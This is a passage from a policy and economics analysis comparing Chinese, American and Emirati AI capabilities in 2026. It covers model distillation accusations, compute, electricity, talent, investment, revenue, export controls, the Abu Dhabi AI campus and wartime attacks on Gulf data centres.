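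In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Their report cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that disguise customers' locations.

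DeepSeek has answered an older accusation, which OpenAI made in January 2025. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the model may have learned from them indirectly because many web pages now contain text written by OpenAI's models. That could well explain some similarities between the companies' models. It would not explain fraudulent accounts, but the evidence for those is in the records of the American companies, which compete with the firms they accuse.

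Even if the accusations are true, 16 million exchanges are a small part of a modern training run. At a generous estimate of 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 160 billion tokens. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion, more than 200 times as many. Distilled data can't replace the long first stage of training, when a model learns from general text, but it could still matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use far less data and its quality is more important.

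K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as an explanation for the weak hacking scores. This could happen because American companies train their public models to refuse requests for cyberattacks, so a rival that copied the models' answers would learn coding but not how to build exploits. K3.1 Pro's later improvement fits this explanation less well, unless Moonshot found another model to copy. The simpler explanation for the improvement is the extra reinforcement learning, which Moonshot could do without any American model.

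Chinese developers also have a legal source of American data. The two House committees found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, so blocking fraudulent accounts would not end the transfer of skill. The committees recommend penalizing illicit extraction and sharing more information about threats. They made these proposals a day after the November rule on remote access took effect, so at the end of 2026 Washington was tightening access to both compute and American models' answers.

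### The forecast of a nine-month gap

Ahmed (2026) forecasts in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Ahmed names three pressures on Chinese developers: export controls, domestic chips and software that are still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation.

Each of these will probably hurt Chinese developers. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies rented about a third of their compute abroad, and the November rule puts most of that at risk. Companies that move to Huawei's chips instead may lose months to software problems, as DeepSeek did when it tried to train R2 on them. If American companies also get better at detecting distillation, Chinese developers will need more compute to make their own training data, when they have less to spare.

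The measurements don't yet show the gap growing. The United States has restricted AI chips since 2022, but over 2025 and 2026 the British estimate of the gap in hacking shrank, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap went from three months to four. In December 2026 UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had "broadly held" since July. However, these results aren't evidence against the forecast, because companies trained the models before the new rule existed. The rule's effects would first appear in the models of 2027.

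At the current rate of progress, a nine-month gap would equal about 10 or 11 points on the ECI, up from an average of 8 in early 2026. That modest increase seems plausible if the United States enforces the rule and Beijing keeps most American H200s out of China. If Beijing lets in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, or the Commerce Department grants many licences, the gap could easily stay where it is.

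### What a short gap leaves out

A benchmark score measures how well one copy of a model does one task at a time, not how many copies a company has the computing capacity to run. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

The same limit applies to AI agents, which can work for hours on software or research. If Chinese and American models were equally good and needed the same compute, the United States could run eight or nine agents for every one in China. Chinese models are often cheaper to run, which narrows the gap, and Nvidia's H20 chips do better at inference than their rated speed suggests. Neither seems likely to close the gap, particularly since American companies can also offer smaller and cheaper models.

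The amount of compute matters most if AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next model. A company with more compute can run more agents and give them more experiments. Its lead in released models could stay at three months for some time while its lead in research grew, and outsiders would see the difference only when the next models came out.

Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for the shortage. Krywko points out that other organisations can then run Moonshot's K3 on their own hardware, so it can reach far more people than Moonshot's chips could serve. But Moonshot can't use those organisations' chips to test ideas for its next model.

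## China's electricity, researchers, money and aims

A country also needs electricity, researchers and money to build advanced AI. China has far more electricity than the United States and a large supply of researchers, but its AI companies earn and invest much less than American ones. How China would use more of these resources depends on the aims of its companies and government.

### Electricity

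China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026). It is also adding power plants much faster. China had 4,160 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, according to the state news agency (新华网, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026). A year earlier it had 3,750 GW, according to CEEP's *Weekly Energy News*, so it added about 410 GW in twelve months.

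American developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, make up 28% of that plan. Progress was slow in the first half of 2026, when developers added about 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants (Gearino, *So Much Solar*, 2026).

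These capacity figures overstate China's advantage because they give what plants could produce at full power. Between January and October 2026, the average Chinese plant produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, about a third of the hours in that period. That was 214 hours less than in the same months of 2025, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Output from larger generating companies rose by only 1.8% while capacity grew by 10.9%, according to official figures reported by the same outlet. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which run for fewer hours than coal plants, and demand may also have been weak.

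Construction has slowed too. China had 3,890 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Mercom India's *Strong Solar Buildout Pushes China's Power Capacity to 3,890 GW* (2026), so it added about 270 GW in the next ten months, compared with almost 400 GW in the same months of 2025. The government plans to add another 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, or 300 GW a year, which is still several times the American rate.

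The wait for a grid connection can matter more to a data-centre developer than the country's total electricity supply. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. American developers can avoid some of this delay by generating their own power. Epoch AI reports that xAI installed gas turbines just over the border in Mississippi to get Colossus 2 running quickly.

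Comparable figures for connecting a Chinese data centre are scarce, but construction times give an upper limit. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI finds that a building takes about two years from the start of its shell to nearly full operation. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. In February 2025, one Horinger building was structurally complete except for some cooling towers, but it didn't start running until May 2026. Epoch AI doesn't explain the delay, but a chip shortage is one possible reason.

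### When power can make up for weaker chips

Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2. China could afford this inefficiency even on a very large scale. Suppose it wanted to match the roughly 16 million H100e that the United States had at the end of 2025, using only chips like those at Horinger:

16 million × 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 34 GW

Running that many chips all year would take about 3% of the electricity China generated in 2025, not counting cooling. But Huawei would need 18 years to make them at its 2026 rate of production. Abundant power lets China run inefficient chips, but it doesn't solve the shortage of chips.

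Cheap power also does little to offset Horinger's higher cost. Building it cost about $47,000 more per H100e than building Colossus 2. An H100e at Colossus 2 uses about 7,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $600 at an assumed price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if Huawei paid nothing for electricity, saving $600 a year would not recover the extra $47,000 within the life of the chips.

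China would gain most if American companies lacked the power to run their chips. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Both want to build quickly in the United States, so they have an interest in making the shortage sound urgent. For now, the gap in chips is too large for a power shortage to close. If half of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 sat unused, the other half would still provide 13 times as much compute as Huawei's entire output.

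This could change in the 2030s if China learns to make chips in much larger numbers. Its grid could then power them quickly, while American developers might still be waiting for transmission lines.

### Researchers

The best-known data on where AI researchers train and work come from the Global AI Talent Tracker by the think tank MacroPolo. MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2022, 47% of them had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, and 18% had earned theirs in the United States.

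Many of these researchers had left China, but a growing number were staying. The share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The United States kept a larger lead among the top 2%, of whom 57% worked there and 12% worked in China.

These figures are from 2022, and the trend towards working in China may have continued since then. They also cover only people who publish. Leading American companies now publish few details of their best models, so some of their most important researchers probably don't appear in conference data.

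DeepSeek built its models mostly with researchers trained in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. China can therefore build models like DeepSeek's without depending on researchers returning from the United States.

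### Investment

Chinese companies will spend about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. That estimate, based on a survey of 13 companies, compares with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026) reports a similar gap in forecasts by the credit-rating agency Moody's, which expects China's leading technology companies to invest $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 and the six largest American cloud companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026 alone.

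The gap between American and Chinese data-centre investment has narrowed. An earlier Rhodium estimate, cited by the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, 2026), put American investment in 2025 at ten times China's. The ratio for 2026 is a little under six.

A dollar buys less compute in China, though. $139 billion would buy about 1.8 million H100e at Horinger's cost per H100e, and $800 billion would buy 25 million at Colossus 2's, a ratio of 14 to one. The real ratio is probably lower because Chinese companies buy and rent some Nvidia chips.

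This calculation also suggests that chips limited China more than money in 2026, since 1.8 million H100e is twice what Huawei will make. Rhodium Group also found that Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Installing the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong at Colossus 2's cost per H100e would take about $19 billion, or a seventh of China's AI investment for the year. The true cost would be somewhat higher because the H200 is an older chip, but Chinese companies could still afford it.

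Money would become a tighter limit if chips became easier to get. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. It also fell at the five largest American cloud companies, from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods, but they raised $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese AI companies still rely on bank loans and selling shares rather than bonds.

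### Revenue

Chinese developers have little income of their own to spend on compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table gives the underlying figures from 张's Chinese news article on the study, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

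| Company | Annualised revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies' AI revenue totals $11 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover selling access to models, so they leave out AI revenue from advertising and other services. DeepSeek's figure is also uncertain. Rhodium Group put it at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

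Chinese developers have many users, but few of them pay. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax, which publishes more detail, had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of them paid. ChatGPT's share is similar, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. Z.ai's subscription costs about 79 yuan ($12) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

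Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to charge for access. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies compete to run models, and released the weights the same day. A day later, 12 competitors were offering the model. By mid-September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Within 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

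Moonshot is trying to recover some of this money through its licence. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year and sell access to Kimi K3 must reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Reuters reported that Moonshot wants up to 30% of related revenue from the American cloud companies. It isn't clear that courts would enforce such a licence on model weights.

Revenue limits spending on compute because a company first has to cover the cost of serving its customers. What remains, as a share of revenue, is its gross margin. Z.ai's was about 26% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium's report, and Anthropic's was about 65%. If those margins held at September's revenue, the two companies would have this much left each year:

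- Z.ai: 26% × $1.8 billion ≈ $470 million
- Anthropic: 65% × $65 billion ≈ $42 billion

Anthropic earns 36 times as much revenue as Z.ai but would have 90 times as much left for research, staff and new compute. Even if Z.ai spent nothing on salaries, its $470 million would pay for only about 6,000 H100 equivalents at Horinger's cost.

Fast growth could change this. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose about 20-fold between January and August 2026, from $74 million to $1.6 billion. But Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined figure rose from $30 billion to $105 billion over the same period. The $75 billion they added is about seven times the six Chinese companies' total revenue.

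Investors can make up for Chinese developers' missing revenue for a while. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Together, the four raised more than half of what OpenAI alone expects to spend on compute in 2026. But this funding depends on investors staying enthusiastic, and the companies could lose it quickly if the stock market fell. By Rhodium's figures, DeepSeek is worth 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic.

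Private investors have been unreliable before. Venture investment in Chinese AI peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021, fell to $7.8 billion in 2023 and was only $10.5 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026).

### What the Chinese state pays for

State-owned funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. Their share is 47% in chips and servers, where banks that are mostly state-owned provide another 14%. Rhodium Group expects any further increase in state investment to go mainly to chips. This fits the government's concern about dependence on foreign suppliers and puts public money where China is weakest.

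In 2025 the Chinese state launched a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund to support chips and AI, according to GMT8 Press' *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China's AI*. The state's "East Data, West Compute" project, which Hanso describes, places data centres in western regions with spare land and power to serve the crowded east.

Model developers get less direct state money, but the government is starting to invest in them. In May 2026 the national chip fund was expected to help lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, alongside Alibaba and Tencent, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* reports that Liang put up 40% of the round's 50 billion yuan himself. State investors can therefore hold a stake in DeepSeek without controlling what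 it builds, though the government has many other ways to influence a Chinese company.

### What China is trying to build

Some Chinese developers want to build the most advanced AI. Liang said in two interviews that DeepSeek's ultimate goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal at the company's cloud conference in September 2025.

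Liang reportedly said much the same in the leaked transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) reports that he wasn't trying to compete for consumer traffic or business revenue. Nobody has publicly authenticated the transcript, but TMTPost had reported the same priorities two months before posts of it spread online. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) also found that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round within days of those posts.

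Founders have reasons to talk up their ambitions to investors, so how they use their chips is better evidence of their aims than their statements are. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve its products. A company that mainly wanted customers would probably use more of its scarce chips to serve them than DeepSeek does.

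Government documents put more weight on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, from the personal blog Tech Trenches, notes that the policy presents AI as a response to labour shortages and dangerous work. The policy's numerical goals measure how widely China uses AI, not how its models compare with American ones.

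Beijing also cares about the frontier. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and AI Plus calls for better basic models. A government could reasonably expect wide use of AI to help with both goals by bringing in revenue, data and practical experience.

*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, which advises the US Congress, also finds that China seeks leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" instead of a single breakthrough model. Fortune (2026) makes a similar case. The commission leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of compute. The shortage surely matters, since a country that can't win on scale has good reason to compete on price and openness.

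Beijing has left 600,000 American H200 chips in Hong Kong to protect demand for Huawei's chips, which suggests that it is not in an urgent national race to AGI. The decision would be strange if Beijing thought the next two years would decide the balance of power. It makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which self-sufficiency matters more than the next few models.

This evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government mainly wants a self-sufficient chip industry and an economy that uses AI widely. The government's aims are less clear than the companies' because it could have unpublished plans.

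### Whether "race" is the right word

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no single threshold that makes a country all-powerful, and that competitors can and will copy whatever the leader builds. Its example is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. The paper therefore disputes the suggestion in the word "race" that both sides are running towards the same finish line and that the first to arrive wins. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also criticizes the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage.

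The objection is a good one against the idea of a permanent victory, unless AI starts to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Nobody knows whether that will happen. Chinese and American companies are also in an ordinary commercial race, competing for customers and watching each other's releases closely.

But the objection gives little reassurance about China's capabilities. If others can copy each advance, a close follower such as China will have most of the leader's abilities within months. Even in the nuclear example, the American monopoly ended when a determined follower caught up. A model that can attack a power grid is just as dangerous if its developer built it to help programmers, and a government can put a commercial model to military use even if it never set out to win a race.

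China's intentions still matter for predicting what it would do if the situation changed. If the leading country slowed down, China might do the same if it were content to follow, but would take the chance to pass the leader if it were trying to win. Intentions also affect whether agreements are possible, since two governments will find it harder to accept limits if each fears the other is seeking dominance.

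If Beijing's intentions changed, it could also put more compute behind a single Chinese project. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that into one national effort, while American compute stays divided among several companies. The group still expects the leading American project to have a modest lead, but thinks China could catch up if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did.

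The scenario's 15% is nearly twice the central estimate of China's share at the end of 2025. If Beijing had pooled two-thirds of China's 1.86 million H100-equivalents, it would have had about 1.2 million, roughly as many as Anthropic and fewer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. To do so, it would have had to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and the other companies whose products its AI Plus policy depends on.

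## The UAE and other states that rely on American chips

Only the United States and China design AI chips in large numbers, so other states depend mainly on Nvidia and other American suppliers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is usually ranked first among these states, largely because of one huge project in Abu Dhabi.

### The case for the UAE

The UAE has plenty of money for AI. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for AI and wants more than $100 billion in assets. The $49 billion equals about a third of what Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, although MGX also invests abroad.

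In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus's first gigawatt the largest such deployment outside the United States. That gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project.

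OpenAI's Abilene site uses about 0.81 kilowatts for each H100e. At that ratio, the full campus could run about as much compute as the five leading American developers had between them at the end of 2025:

5 GW ÷ 0.81 kilowatts ≈ 6.2 million H100e

Gulf states can offer cheap energy (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026), but the campus would need a large expansion of the grid. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

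The UAE also builds data centres faster than the United States, but only slightly. Just Security cites a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the 2026 war, compared with two years in the United States.

The UAE also has its own model developers. The best known are the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that makes the Falcon models, and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI.

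### What is running in December 2026

None of the campus is in normal operation yet. On December 8, 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings, which will supply 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings are entering commissioning, when engineers test a new site's equipment, and that Khazna is starting to mobilise for the next phase. The other 4.8 gigawatts of the campus are still to come. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

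Even 200 megawatts could power more computing than Horinger, China's largest known site, has. By Just Security's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the two buildings could hold about 70,000, or 175,000 H100e, which is twice Horinger's capacity. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, they could hold about 250,000 H100e, as much as OpenAI had available to train GPT-6 Astra.

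The number of chips in the buildings is unclear. G42 once hoped for 100,000 a year, but the US government didn't approve the first 35,000 Blackwells until November 2025, and only a "first batch" had reached the company by July 2026.

The UAE has 35 to 58 other data centres in operation, according to industry counts cited by the German broadcaster DW. Most of them presumably do ordinary cloud computing.

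### The ranking that put the UAE second

By contrast, TRG Datacenters' widely repeated list, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, ranks the UAE second in the world, with 23.1 million H100e, and China seventh. Dividing each country's computing power by its number of chips shows that the list's figures cannot all be right.

| Country | Compute in the ranking | Chips in the ranking | H100e per chip |
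|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million H100e | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million H100e | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million H100e | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million H100e | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 H100e | 629,000 | 0.6 |

Nvidia's B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so no chip on sale is close to 123. The UAE's total is also larger than Epoch AI's estimate of about 22 million H100e for the whole world at the end of 2025.

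The ranking almost certainly counts planned sites. It gives the UAE 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus will have, and Khazna hadn't finished any buildings there in 2025. It also implies 0.28 kilowatts per H100e, about a third of Abilene's figure, which suggests that someone estimated the computing power of chips that don't exist yet. The odd ratio of compute to chips most likely arose because the source data had estimates of the planned sites' computing power but not of their chips, so the compute column includes those sites and the chip column leaves them out.

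If all 188,000 chips were B300s, they would supply 470,000 H100e, about 2% of the published figure. Some of those chips may also have been planned.

China's figure, by contrast, is too low. TRG Datacenters used Epoch AI's database of known clusters, which misses much of China's computing power. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times the ranking's figure.

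### Hosting chips and controlling them

The UAE needs American permission for its chips. Washington relaxed its rules in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the terms depend on who receives the chips and who uses them.

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
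| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed |

Just Security describes this as "near-unfettered access" for the government and G42. That is fair for now, but G42's approval lasts only nine months. To keep the approval without a new application, G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule doesn't define, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

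G42, the UAE's national AI champion, is considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of the company. Giving up majority ownership may therefore be the UAE's easiest way to keep G42 supplied with chips.

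The government agencies' approval has no expiry date, so they could in principle buy chips even if G42 lost its approval. But Washington could withdraw the agencies' approval as quickly as it granted it. The July rule took effect four days before it was formally published, without a public comment period.

In return, the UAE had to promise to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Just Security notes that the first approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy. It also argues that the new arrangement could be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes.

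Approved buyers still have to follow American rules on how customers use the chips. Just Security warned in July that Chinese companies might rent compute in the UAE now that the old licence conditions no longer applied. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap by applying its limit on Chinese customers to data centres "wherever located".

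American companies will also use much of the hardware. DW describes Stargate UAE as a cluster for OpenAI and other US companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the cluster will be able to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. Those models would belong to American companies, which could withdraw them.

OpenAI may not stay the main customer. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and that the Abu Dhabi campus has apparently stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE. If OpenAI withdrew, G42 might have more compute for its own models, or it might be left with an expensive site and no tenant.

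### If the UAE seized the hardware

If the UAE took over the first two buildings when they were full of chips, it would have enough hardware for a single training run. With 175,000 to 250,000 H100e, it would take six to eight weeks to supply the 246 million H100-hours that Grok 4 needed. The speculative figure for a leading 2026 model would take three and a half to five months.

It would have little compute left for experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute. It would also probably have to run the chips without the engineers from OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia who know how to run them.

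Chips also break. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 70,000 GPUs would have more than 6,000 such faults a year. Restarting a chip fixes some faults, but others require a new chip, and the UAE would have to smuggle in the replacements.

The larger loss would be new chips. If the largest American data centres keep doubling in capacity every seven months, a site that stays the same size will shrink to an eighth of its current size relative to them in under two years. The UAE would fall behind in the same way if it seized nothing and Washington stopped supplying chips. Its data centres would keep working and could run existing models for years, but the country would lose any chance of keeping up with the leader.

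Model weights might be worth more to the UAE than the chips. If an American developer kept a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, anyone who copied its weights would have the trained model without having to train it. Just Security warns that the July rule makes copying harder to prevent, because the US government now has less oversight of Gulf data centres. The developer could encrypt the weights or delete them remotely, but might not do so before they were copied.

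The UAE has strong reasons not to try any of this. The campus is next to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the country has been under attack from Iran. The UAE would be taking a few months' worth of compute from the United States, which helps defend it.

### Emirati models and researchers

The UAE's own models are well behind the frontier. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was one of the largest open-weight models of its time. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens:

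6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Less than two years later, xAI used about 130 times as much compute to train Grok 4. The institute trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud, so even its flagship model depended on an American company's hardware.

MBZUAI and G42 released the reasoning model K2 Think in 2025. Its developers built it by further training Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

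Both Abu Dhabi groups publish their models' weights. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Emirati models must be further behind the American frontier than China's. DW reports that Arabic AI models still have quality problems.

For the UAE, a shortage of researchers is probably harder to fix than a shortage of chips. Emirati salaries compete with Silicon Valley's, but the UAE is not yet a top-tier country for AI engineers, according to an Atlantic Council report cited by DW. Just Security reports that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, while the equivalent share is nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. Most of the others presumably came from abroad, and some could leave if the UAE became unsafe.

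The UAE's government may not be trying to build frontier AI. Just Security finds that most new Gulf deals are for applying existing technology, such as G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. Even before the war, the UAE's AI minister had described a measured expansion in line with demand.

### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

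Hendrycks and his co-authors described missile strikes on data centres as the last step in escalating efforts to stop a rival's AI project. Iran's attacks show that a state can strike data centres for other reasons, since Just Security sees them as a way to press Washington into a ceasefire. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that analysts saw the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war, because AI is becoming more important to strategy.

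The attacks have changed the plans, but construction continues. The Straits Times reports that the first gigawatt will probably go ahead on the original site with some added protection. The other four will probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground, with interceptors to shoot down drones and missiles. Officials are considering building inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says that work is going as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

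Splitting the campus into five one-gigawatt sites would make it harder to destroy. The sites would serve customers as well as a single campus would, but slower links between them would make them less useful for the largest training runs, so the UAE would lose some of its appeal.

The war also makes building in the UAE more expensive. Just Security modelled the effect of a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The insurance would cost $150 million a year for a $30 billion project. Under these fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE is likely to earn lower returns than one in the United States.

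*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) calls it "misguided" to treat the March attacks as the end of the Gulf's AI ambitions. The finished buildings in Abu Dhabi support this view. The remaining 4 gigawatts are more doubtful, because they depend on companies that can choose a safer country.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but is further behind. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Abilene's capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost nearly $230 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would pay for about 1% of the plan.

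Saudi Arabia's Humain once advertised plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Like G42, it received approval for Blackwell chips in November 2025, in its case enough for a 100-megawatt data centre. At least some arrived that December. Washington hasn't given Saudi buyers the licence-free access that it gave G42, though Just Security predicts that they will ask for it.

### Europe, India and East Asia

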